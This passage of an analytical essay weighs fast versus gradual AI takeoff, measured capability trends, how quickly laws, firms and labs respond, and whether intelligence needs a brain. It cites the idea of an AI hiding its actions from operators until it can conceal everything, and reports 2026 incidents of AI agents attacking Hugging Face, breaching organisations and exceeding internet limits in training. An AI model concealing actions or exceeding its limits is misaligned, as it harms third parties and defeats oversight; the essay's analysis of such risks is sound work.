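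Yudkowsky's argument allowed for a takeoff of two years. In the comments on *What I Think, If Not Why*, Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. The reply was that the takeoff would still be local, and that keeping a project secret for two years was difficult but not unheard of. A two-year takeoff therefore gives the world much less warning if only one company knows it has begun.

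Hanson said in 2011 that there was a small chance Yudkowsky was right, and that some people ought to work on the danger.

### Christiano's case for gradual change

Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one. He thought the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, providing almost as much growth and military capability as the more intelligent one would. The more intelligent AI would then arrive in a world that was already changing very quickly.

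In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky accepted that there would be precursors but denied that they would have nearly as much effect. The first nuclear pile was almost critical an hour before it became critical, but earlier experimental piles had produced little net power. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but these were not aeroplanes that flew at a fifth of the Flyer's speed. Similarly, an AI that wants to act against its operators could wait while it can conceal only 95% of what it does and act once it can conceal everything, so that a small gain in ability produces a large change in behaviour.

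He also doubted that useful AI would show up in the economy so soon. People could already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the time went on bureaucracy, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly help. He expected world output to keep growing by about 5% a year until an AI abruptly killed everyone, which would mean that ordinary economic growth is no sign of safety.

#### The chimpanzee–human argument

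*Continuing the takeoffs debate* describes a well-known argument for a fast takeoff. Humans became much more capable only a few million years after their ancestors diverged from those of chimpanzees, which was very rapid compared with earlier progress. AI might therefore also start improving very rapidly at some point.

Christiano replied that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not usefulness, and that progress on a quality that isn't being selected for can be very uneven. Chimpanzees might have been far more useful if they had been bred for usefulness over millions of years. AI developers do aim for usefulness, so he expected it to rise more steadily in AI.

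Yudkowsky thought chimpanzees were useless for a different reason: their intelligence isn't general. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, but those brains can also build nuclear plants. Evolution could add only so many genes after humans and chimpanzees diverged, so there must be fairly small changes to a brain's design that open up many new kinds of work at once. AI developers might come across one too.

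I'm inclined to draw a narrower conclusion from the chimpanzee case than either of them did.

It is good evidence that a small change in design can sometimes produce a large change in ability, but weak evidence about how often developers will find such changes, because it is a single case and evolution searched differently from the way developers do. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* examined Christiano's reply critically, and its author still moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

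Christiano's view is easier to test. If world output doubles over four years while people are still in charge, Yudkowsky was wrong about the economy. If output keeps growing at its usual rate, both men can say that takeoff has not started.

### How often technologies jump

Past technologies offer a larger sample than a comparison of two ape species. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) looked for cases in which progress suddenly jumped far ahead of its earlier trend. The researchers chose technologies in which they suspected a jump, collected historical figures, and measured each jump in years of progress at the old rate. For example, if a record stands at 600 units, has been rising by two units a year, and reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which is a discontinuity of 95 years.

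They counted discontinuities of at least ten years, and called those of at least 100 years large. A discontinuity was "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new figure plainly fell outside it. The main counts were:

- Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more.
- The researchers found 88 of these discontinuities, of which 39 were large.
- Only 14 were both large and robust. They occurred in 12 of the trends, and ten events caused them.

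*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events, which include the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the first intercontinental missile and nuclear weapons. In the thousand or so years before nuclear weapons, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

Because the group was looking for jumps, 12 trends in 38 is at best an upper limit on how common they are. On average, large robust discontinuities accounted for 14% of the progress in a trend. Such jumps are uncommon but possible, so plans for AI should allow for them. Neither of the two AI trends, image recognition from 2010 to 2012 and chess from 1984 to 2018, had a discontinuity of ten years or more.

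Some of the details favour Christiano. AI Impacts separated features of a product, such as the size of a ship, from measures closer to the product's purpose, such as how much cotton a worker can clean in a day. It found 73 discontinuities in 16 trends in product features, but only two, neither large, in six trends in product performance. Progress seems to be smoother on the things people are mainly trying to improve, although six trends is a very small sample. The steamship Great Eastern, for example, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years.

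Other details fit Yudkowsky's point about thresholds. Aeroplanes became faster gradually but could not set a transatlantic record until they could fly some 1,600 miles without stopping. When one did so in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the record-holding liner. Grace noted that people who tracked rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted the similar jump that came with intercontinental missiles. A jump in what a technology achieves can therefore come from steady progress that people could have measured beforehand.

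Grace also found that jumps often came with a lasting change in growth rate. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds for AI, a jump would be a reason to prepare for faster progress afterward.

### The measured pace up to October 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measurement of how fast AI is advancing. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI models on the same tasks. It then estimates each model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour, though the model itself may need only a few minutes.

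METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for its GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is a 61-fold increase in 29 months, or a doubling about every five months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gave about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. These values are less exact than they look, as METR's March 2026 correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

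The doubling time depends on where the series starts. In METR's January table it was about 196 days since 2019, 131 since 2023, and 89 since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. Anthropic's figure was roughly four months.

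A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so a model with a 16-hour horizon needs about 3.4 more doublings to reach it. That takes ten months at 89 days per doubling, almost 14 months at four months per doubling, and about 22 months at 196 days. The evidence favours one of the shorter doubling times for recent progress, but the 89-day estimate covers only two years and predates the correction.

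METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, it needs enough tasks that are long and hard enough for the model to fail. Once a model completes nearly all of them, many different horizons fit the results about equally well. "At least 16 hours" is therefore a lower limit, and nobody can use it to tell whether progress sped up or slowed down in 2026. METR also said that its June figures were not robust. It does not appear to have published a time horizon since then, including for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September.

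The research group Epoch AI still scores the newest models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives that model a score of 167. The best score therefore rose by about nine points a year between GPT-4 and o1, and by about 14 a year between o1 and GPT-6 Astra. Epoch found that progress sped up in about April 2024. Using data up to 1 September 2026, it later estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, which suggests that the pace has been roughly steady since then.

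Epoch's steady pace is consistent with METR's rapid doubling. If each 15-point gain on the index came with an eightfold increase in time horizon, a steady 15 points a year would mean that the horizon doubled every four months. An index point has no fixed meaning outside the index, so no one can tell from the scores alone how much more useful or dangerous a model has become.

Both series also become uninformative at about the point where Bostrom's takeoff begins. METR measures a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it, so a task that nobody can do has no length on its scale. Benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once they all answer nearly everything correctly. The trends so far come from a period in which human researchers did much of the work and companies kept buying more chips. Beyond human level, AI might do most of the research and progress might speed up sharply, or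 slow experiments and a shortage of chips might hold it back, and the four-month doublings in 2026 are compatible with either outcome.

Davidson's measure starts before AI reaches human level, so people could track takeoff as it happens. They would need regular estimates of how many cognitive tasks AI can readily do across the economy, including law, teaching, management and science. A time horizon for software tasks covers only a small part of that work.

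## Whether institutions and safety research can keep up

Whether AI is advancing too fast depends both on its measured pace and on how long governments, companies and safety researchers take to respond.

### The stages of adaptation

A response to a new AI capability protects nobody until people have noticed the capability, agreed on what to do, built the response, and spread it to the places where harm could occur. Suppose a new model can find security holes in the software that runs waterworks. Testers notice this after two months, regulators and owners take another eight months to agree on a standard, engineers take six months to write the fixes, and the last waterworks installs them eight months later. The response takes two years, and engineering accounts for only a quarter of that.

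Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe a similar process as a cycle. People identify and assess the risks, find and compare responses, then carry out the best ones and measure whether they work. They call a society that can do this well "resilient". They also say a response can stall even when some people know what to do, because others may not share their understanding, institutions may lack money or skill, and countries may fail to coordinate. For example, most people understood the harm from smoking decades before governments did much to reduce it.

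Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" in a narrow sense, to mean reducing the expected harm from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them. For example, a company worried about AI-written phishing emails can hide its employees' contact details so that criminals have fewer people to write to, and train employees to recognise the emails that do arrive. It can also keep false documents on its servers so that a thief who gets in can't trust what he steals. These measures don't change the AI itself, as much friendly AI work does, so that work counts as adaptation only in the wider sense that includes new safety methods.

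"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" argues that adapting to AI will matter more as AI becomes cheaper to develop, because governments cannot supervise an ever-growing number of small developers. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's appearance in the most advanced models and the point when this falling cost makes it widely available. During that time, people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI, and can prepare.

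Toner thinks it is a mistake to try to keep a dangerous capability out of the wrong hands forever. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. At first inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. AI capabilities do become cheaper in this way. Within a couple of years, a laptop's gaming chip can often do what once needed a world-class computing cluster.

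Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of models that anyone can download, and testers can lengthen it by forecasting a capability before it arrives. Toner cites trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. She thought these already gave enough warning about known pathogens for work on defences to begin.

The gap between closed and open-weight models roughly measures the buffer. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't withdraw it or monitor its use. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on its capabilities index. At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, eight points is nearly seven months of progress. The four-month and seven-month figures can differ because a sudden improvement in the best closed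 model widens the gap in points immediately, while the lag in months grows only as time passes.

Open-weight models lag closed ones by a similar amount on cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested leading models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier on the short tasks, and one released almost seven months earlier on the simulated attacks. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. But a later estimate from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, dated October 2026, puts the cyber lag at six to seven months, so it isn't clear that the lag is still shrinking.

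In the waterworks example, a seven-month buffer would run out three months before regulators and owners agreed on a standard and 17 months before the last waterworks was safe.

The lag is an imperfect measure of how long defenders have. Attackers may need months to turn a downloaded model into a working operation, which gives defenders more time. But some attackers can misuse a closed model as soon as its developer sells access, by getting around its safeguards. Toner herself did not like society's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. She was also writing about people misusing AI, and was much less hopeful that adaptation would work against an AI takeover. A model with bad goals of its own could do harm before anyone copies it, so there may be no buffer against that danger.

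### How long responses take

If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, it doubles six times in two years. By the time a response that takes two years is ready, AI systems will have 2^6 = 64 times the time horizon of those it was designed for. If it was designed for a 16-hour horizon, the horizon will by then be 1,024 hours, or about six months of full-time work. The multiple is about 13 if the doubling time is 196 days, and almost 300 if it is 89 days.

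Some responses keep most of their value as AI models improve, while others become outdated. A hospital's backup generator works whether a storm, a human attacker or an AI caused the power cut. But a rule requiring developers to check whether a model can do two days of work unaided is useless once every model can.

Delays also pile up. If a new capability appears every four months and each needs its own two-year response, institutions will have six responses under way at any time. An agency with staff for only two would fall further behind each year.

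#### Law

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021 without specific rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added those rules during negotiations, and the law entered into force in August 2024. The Commission could not enforce the rules for those models until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes. By August 2026, METR had measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for a later model, more than 270 times as long.

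The duties for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, will take effect later. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reported that the EU had postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027, or from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The 16-month delay is long enough for four more doublings at the recent pace.

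Governments can act sooner if they ask less of companies. In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* described the arrangement as self-policing, and no court can enforce it.

#### Firms

Firms are responding faster than lawmakers, but more slowly than AI is advancing. The share of US firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. Over the same eight months, an AI time horizon that doubles every four months would quadruple.

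Individual employees are ahead of their firms in adopting AI. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) cites a finding that 40% of US employees used AI at work, up from 20% in 2023, and notes that the internet took around five years to reach the adoption level AI reached in two. Anthropic sells AI, and these figures include people who use it only rarely. Adoption also varies greatly among large companies. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) scored each company on how far it had deployed AI, and two-thirds of those that scored 4 or 5 in 2025 were in the technology sector.

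These figures matter for safety because the same firms have to adopt protective tools. A company that takes four years to approve an AI system for its accounts will probably not install an AI-based defence in four weeks, while criminals can use new AI tools without a procurement department's approval.

#### Laboratories

AI companies can respond fastest because the people who notice a problem often work in the same building as those who can stop it. The dates of three sets of incidents in 2026 show how quickly companies can respond. These dates come mainly from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), and Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

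| Incident in 2026 | Occurred | Company discovered its part | Disclosed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face | Containment from 20 July; training pause announced 18 August |
| Anthropic models breached three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Halts to some tests and training, reported 31 August |
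| An OpenAI agent exceeded its limits in training | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September | Affected run stopped; wider pause announced by 25 September |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the July attack to work out that its own agents were probably responsible, and Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack by then. In Anthropic's case, at least three months passed between the earliest breach and the disclosure. Developers would not have that long with a model that people can't correct after a mistake. The process looks much quicker if only the dates of the third incident are counted, though the Associated Press tied the wider pause to agents' activity earlier in the summer.

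### Slow diffusion and *AI as Normal Technology*

If firms and public services adopt AI slowly, the rest of society may have more time than the progress of the models suggests. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made this case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They regard AI as "normal" in the way electricity is, and reject treating it as a separate species (Berkman Klein Center, 2025). In slides on the essay, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the making of products, their early use, and the later changes in how people work. A large language model is an invention in this sense and an AI code editor is a product, and testing the model doesn't show whether the editor is useful.

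AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, quotes much of the evidence in *AI as Normal Technology*. That evidence includes a list of about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about individuals by predicting what they will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One reason was safety, since complicated models are hard to test for every situation they will meet. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis had done well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each improvement had to prove safe before developers could test the next one more widely.

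"AI as Normal Technology" also questions how much headline adoption figures mean. By August 2024, 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but it was used for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

Other evidence suggests that AI adoption is slow in some sectors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that medical AI with human-level accuracy in research often takes another three to five years to reach wide use, while regulators approve it and doctors learn to work with it. Software developers, who face few such barriers, widely adopted coding assistants within one to four years of release.

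The AI Futures Project replied that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. Hospitals were slow to buy sepsis software, but the reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking an institution first. I think this is a fair point about informal use, but it is weaker against the claim about high-stakes systems, because a doctor who asks ChatGPT for a second opinion can still ignore it.

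The more serious disagreement is about where the danger comes from. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy it, so faster progress in methods does not directly matter. The AI Futures Project expects the laboratories to adopt new AI first and use it on AI research, because they are very good at using AI and need no regulator's approval to use it internally. If research then speeds up enough, they could have far more capable systems before hospitals finish installing the old ones. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that competition may push companies to hand most of their software research to AI agents, leaving people less able to notice accidents or bad goals. An article in Lawfare objects to licensing new models at release because some of the most serious future risks might come from systems that companies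 run internally.

The 2026 incidents support this part of the reply. They occurred while companies were testing or training their own models, so slow adoption by customers could not have prevented them. The incidents do not show that a laboratory can turn faster research into an enormous lead, which the AI Futures Project's scenario also requires.

Productivity statistics cannot settle the disagreement yet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the lack of a visible effect on the whole economy is consistent with both slow adoption and a "J-curve", in which firms first spend time and money reorganising and gain only later. Supporters of fast diffusion add that today's figures are weak evidence about systems that could remove the obstacles to their own use.

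### Speeding up protection as well as risk

AI may also change the speed of the response. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) argues that people should speed up the development of AI tools that reduce risk. If a dangerous capability will arrive in 20 months and the defence against it in 24, developing the defence six months sooner would have it ready before the danger arrives. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect the market to supply many useful tools eventually, but think some could arrive months or years earlier if people prepared the data, built ways to measure success, or persuaded companies to devote computing power to them.

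Their proposals cover every stage of a response. Forecasting tools could help people notice a threat sooner. Automated negotiation and treaty monitoring could help rival companies or countries agree. AI could do alignment research or screen for dangerous viruses, and better interfaces and trusted brands could help people adopt these defences. They suggested that about 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on this work.

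In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) thinks AI that improves AI would probably speed up the work that creates risk more than the work that reduces it. Capabilities could advance faster than safety research, a company's own deliberation, and society's ability to understand what was happening. Larger jumps between models would also give people less chance to learn from moderately powerful ones. If AI research went ten times as fast, a response that took two years would arrive after 20 years' worth of progress at the human pace.

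The waterworks example shows why protection might fall behind. If AI made engineering ten times faster but didn't speed up the other stages, the six months of engineering would shrink to 18 days, yet the response would still take more than 18 months. Developing a new model also has slow steps, but most don't need the consent of hundreds of outside organisations. Alignment research is an intermediate case, because AI could write and run many of the experiments while people still have to decide whether to trust the results.

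There is a good case that defenders can keep up, at least in cybersecurity. They can use the best closed models months before attackers have an equivalent, and Bernardi and colleagues suggest that those models could find and fix security holes faster than widely available ones exploit them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) makes a similar case for AI that learns a system's normal activity and contains attacks before a person notices them.

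But a fast fix can do harm if it spreads slowly. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received them. The defenders would have been safer with less time between the third and fourth stages of adaptation.

### Whether the pace is a choice

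People could slow AI down instead of trying to respond faster. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) gives a formal reason to consider this. In one version of its model, a technology starts out harmful, and the rate at which people find a way to make it safe may fall as its use grows. Suppose the rate is 0.2 a year while few people use the technology and 0.05 once everyone does. The chance of finding the remedy within two years is then 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%, at small scale and about 10% at large scale. Waiting also gives people time to learn how dangerous the technology is.

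Pauses in 2026 show that AI companies can slow down when they want to. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, and a hold until 28 August on its largest planned training run of that kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests.

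A single company made each of these decisions, and most of the pauses were short. If every developer paused for two weeks, systems would have 59 times their original horizon by the end of a two-year response, instead of 64 times. Two weeks may be enough for a company to repair its own controls, but it makes almost no difference to a legislature. If developers instead doubled the time between doublings to eight months, the multiple would fall to eight.

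Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for something closer to this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (September 2026). Neither company's commitment included training more slowly. In February, Anthropic had dropped an earlier pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* linked the change to competition.

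Others rejected a general slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need one and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, September 2026). Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. The Washington Free Beacon opinion piece *The Perils of Pausing AI* accepts that AI carries immense risks but argues that the safety movement's proposals could not meaningfully reduce them, just as a treaty did not stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

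An article from the Knight First Amendment Institute compares enforcement with limiting nuclear weapons, which has taken an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and was possible only because the weapons need enriched uranium. The nearest equivalent for AI is advanced chips. Toner thinks export controls on them could limit how many organisations build the huge clusters that train the most advanced models, but can't stop someone from running a model with older capabilities on eight chips in a basement. Such controls might therefore slow new capabilities but do little about those that have already spread.

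## Whether human-level intelligence can run on something other than a brain

Only people are known to do the full range of intellectual work, and they do it with living tissue. If some of that work needs a property that only living tissue has, today's fast progress in AI will stop short of human level, however many chips companies buy.

### Performance, cost and consciousness

Substrate independence is the claim that what a system can do depends on how it is organised, not on what it is made of. This holds for addition. An abacus and a pocket calculator have almost nothing physical in common, but people can add 17 and 25 with either. It doesn't hold for wetness, since a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. The dispute is about whether intelligence is more like addition or wetness.

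People use the phrase for at least three claims, and each could be true without the next:

- The performance claim is that a system of some other material can do intellectual work as well as people do.
- The cost claim is that it can do so cheaply enough for somebody to build and use it.
- The consciousness claim is that it would have experiences, so that being that system would feel like something.

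A machine that designed bridges as well as the best engineers, but at $10 million a drawing, would support the performance claim and count against the cost claim. It might also have no experiences at all, but that wouldn't affect when AGI arrives, which depends only on performance and cost. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), also separates intelligence, which he takes to be about what a system can do, from consciousness, which he takes to be about whether being that system feels like anything. He doubts that AI on its present course will become conscious, but someone can share that doubt and still expect AGI soon.

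### Functionalism and multiple realizability

The philosophical case for substrate independence began with pain. In the 1960s some philosophers held that each kind of mental state is identical to some kind of brain state. Hilary Putnam objected in 1967 that humans, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem able to feel pain although their nervous systems differ greatly. If pain were one physical kind of state, all these animals would have to share it, and so would any robot or Martian that could possibly feel pain. Putnam thought this was almost certainly false. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives his argument in this form:

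1. At least some kinds of mental state can occur in physically different kinds of system.
2. If a kind of mental state can do that, it is not identical to any one physical kind.
3. So at least some kinds of mental state are not identical to any one physical kind.

Philosophers call the first premise multiple realizability. It supports functionalism, the view that a mental state's causes and effects determine what kind of state it is. On this view, pain is whatever state results from injury and leads to a belief that one is hurt, a wish for relief, and perhaps a cry. Ned Block and Jerry Fodor pointed out in 1972 that a device is likewise a mousetrap because of what it does to mice, whatever its parts.

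Jerry Fodor argued in 1974 that psychology would keep its own laws even if every mental event is a physical event. Zenon Pylyshyn later gave an example that shows why. A man in the United States sees a car crash, runs to a telephone and dials 9, then 1. Anyone who knows what he saw and what he wants can predict that he will dial another 1. A scientist who followed only the man's neurons and muscles would miss the pattern, because people can learn the emergency number, notice an accident and move their fingers in many physically different ways.

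These arguments make it reasonable to try to build intelligence from other materials, but they don't show that anyone will succeed. Rejecting them doesn't rule out AGI either. David Lewis replied to Putnam that pain could be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs, just as the winning lottery number can be 61 one week and 3 the next. A philosopher who agrees with Lewis can say that planning is one physical process in brains and another in chips, and still expect machines to plan.

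#### Doubts about how common it is

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), asked how many real cases of multiple realization there are. To count, two systems must do the same job in relevantly different ways, and the difference must be more than ordinary variation. A waiter's corkscrew and one with two levers qualify, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, but two waiter's corkscrews in different colours don't, because colour doesn't affect how they pull corks. Polger and Shapiro found that many favourite examples from nature fail this test, though they accepted the eye as a real case. They also thought that artificial intelligence gave no good support for multiple realizability.

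Some defenders of substrate independence fall back on the claim that mental states could occur in other materials even if they never have. In *Evidence and Modality*, Polger and Shapiro reply that a claim about possibility also needs evidence, and that it should be harder to establish when there are no actual cases.

Their demand for evidence is reasonable, but they ask whether a machine and a person can be in the same psychological state, which the performance claim doesn't require. An AI that proves a theorem by a method unlike anything in a mathematician's head may fail their test, but it has still proved the theorem. Evidence for the performance claim has to come from the work machines do, and comparisons between octopuses and people add little to it.

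### What the Church–Turing thesis adds

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. The Church–Turing thesis is that such a machine can carry out every effective computation, meaning any calculation a person could do by following exact steps. Turing also showed that one "universal" machine can imitate all the others. Given enough memory, an ordinary computer is a universal machine.

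The Church-Turing thesis does not show that a computer can do anything a brain can do, because it leaves open whether everything a brain does is a step-by-step calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* warns that recent writers on the mind often misunderstand the thesis. In *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, Gualtiero Piccinini (2007) examined the best-known attempts to derive from the thesis the view that computation explains mental abilities, and judged them unsound. He regards that view as an empirical hypothesis, which needs evidence about brains.

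Seth distinguishes two stronger theses about physical systems: a modest one, that a Turing machine can compute any function a physical system can compute, and a bold one, that it can compute anything a physical system does. Only the bold thesis would guarantee an exact simulation of a brain, and Seth finds it unconvincing. Brains may depend on continuous electrical fields, fine differences in timing, or chemicals that drift freely between cells, some of which a digital computer can only approximate.

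Approximation may be enough for AGI, however. Computers already approximate continuous and random processes, and a person doesn't give exactly the same answer on two different days. An AI would need to be accurate enough to do work as good as a person's.

The thesis still implies that if somebody can reduce a kind of intellectual work to exact steps, the work needs no special material, only time and memory. But it sets no limit on how much time or memory. A program might need ten billion years to write a legal brief, so the thesis doesn't support the cost claim.

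### Chalmers's emulation argument

David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives the most direct argument for the performance claim. To emulate a brain, as he uses the word, is to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. "AI" in his argument means AI of at least human level:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
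3. If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

He uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts are governed by laws and affect each other in lawful ways. Every other organ appears to be a machine, so it would be surprising if the brain were not. He supports the second premise with the idea that people can simulate small physical processes as closely as they like, and with the steady progress they have made in doing so. The third premise follows if intelligence is a matter of behaviour. Defeaters are events that stop people from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build AI.

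Chalmers thought the most important remaining objection to human-level machine intelligence was that the brain is not entirely mechanical. For example, a non-physical mind might affect what the brain does in ways no machine could reproduce. He saw little evidence for this but did not consider the matter settled.

He adds a shorter argument. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and faster. An opponent could reply that evolution had billions of years and may have been extraordinarily lucky.

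The conclusion is weaker than it sounds because "before long" means within centuries. Chalmers said in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100. The argument also leaves out the cost of running an emulation. If the first one needs the output of a power station, all four statements are still true, but hardly anyone will use it.

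#### Replacing the brain one neuron at a time

In one thought experiment, tiny devices replace the neurons in a chess player's brain one at a time, until no biological ones are left. Each device learns how a neuron responds to every pattern of incoming signals, then replaces it. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so they respond as before, and the player makes the same moves. If no single replacement changes the signals, replacing every neuron doesn't either, and the player remains as good at chess as before.

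Chalmers uses this thought experiment to argue that consciousness would probably not disappear as neurons are replaced. That conclusion requires extra assumptions about what a person would notice. The conclusion about behaviour requires only the assumption that a device can reproduce everything a neuron does that affects its neighbours.

But the dispute is mostly about that assumption. Someone who thinks that neurons exploit a process no device can reproduce will say that the player gets worse after the first few thousand neurons are replaced. Small errors could add up over 86 billion neurons, although brains tolerate the loss of some cells.

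Replacing neurons with chips also raises practical objections. Groups of neurons are much smaller than the chips meant to replace them, operate on different timing, and run on glucose. Surgeons implanted the first Jarvik artificial heart in 1982, and decades later mechanical hearts are still mostly a temporary measure, even though the heart is a far simpler organ than the brain. These problems come from fitting artificial parts into a living body, and running a complete emulation on a separate computer would avoid most of them.

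### Penrose, Dreyfus and Searle

The physicist Roger Penrose argued in 1994 that no computational machine could emulate human thought. As Chalmers describes Penrose's view, the brain is a mechanical system, but it uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that people could then build artificial systems that use the same processes.

This reply preserves the performance claim, but it implies that AGI would take considerably longer to build. If Penrose is right, the computers that companies are installing in data centres are the wrong kind of machine for AGI. Scientists would first have to find the process in living neurons, and engineers would have to make devices that use it. Penrose's view is therefore a better reason to expect AGI to take a long time than to expect that it will never arrive.

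Penrose's main examples came from mathematical understanding, however, and AI models running on ordinary chips have recently done very well at mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits the language model GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks that had been open for decades. If Penrose answered that the model found a proof without understanding it, he would be giving up the claim that no algorithm can do the work itself.

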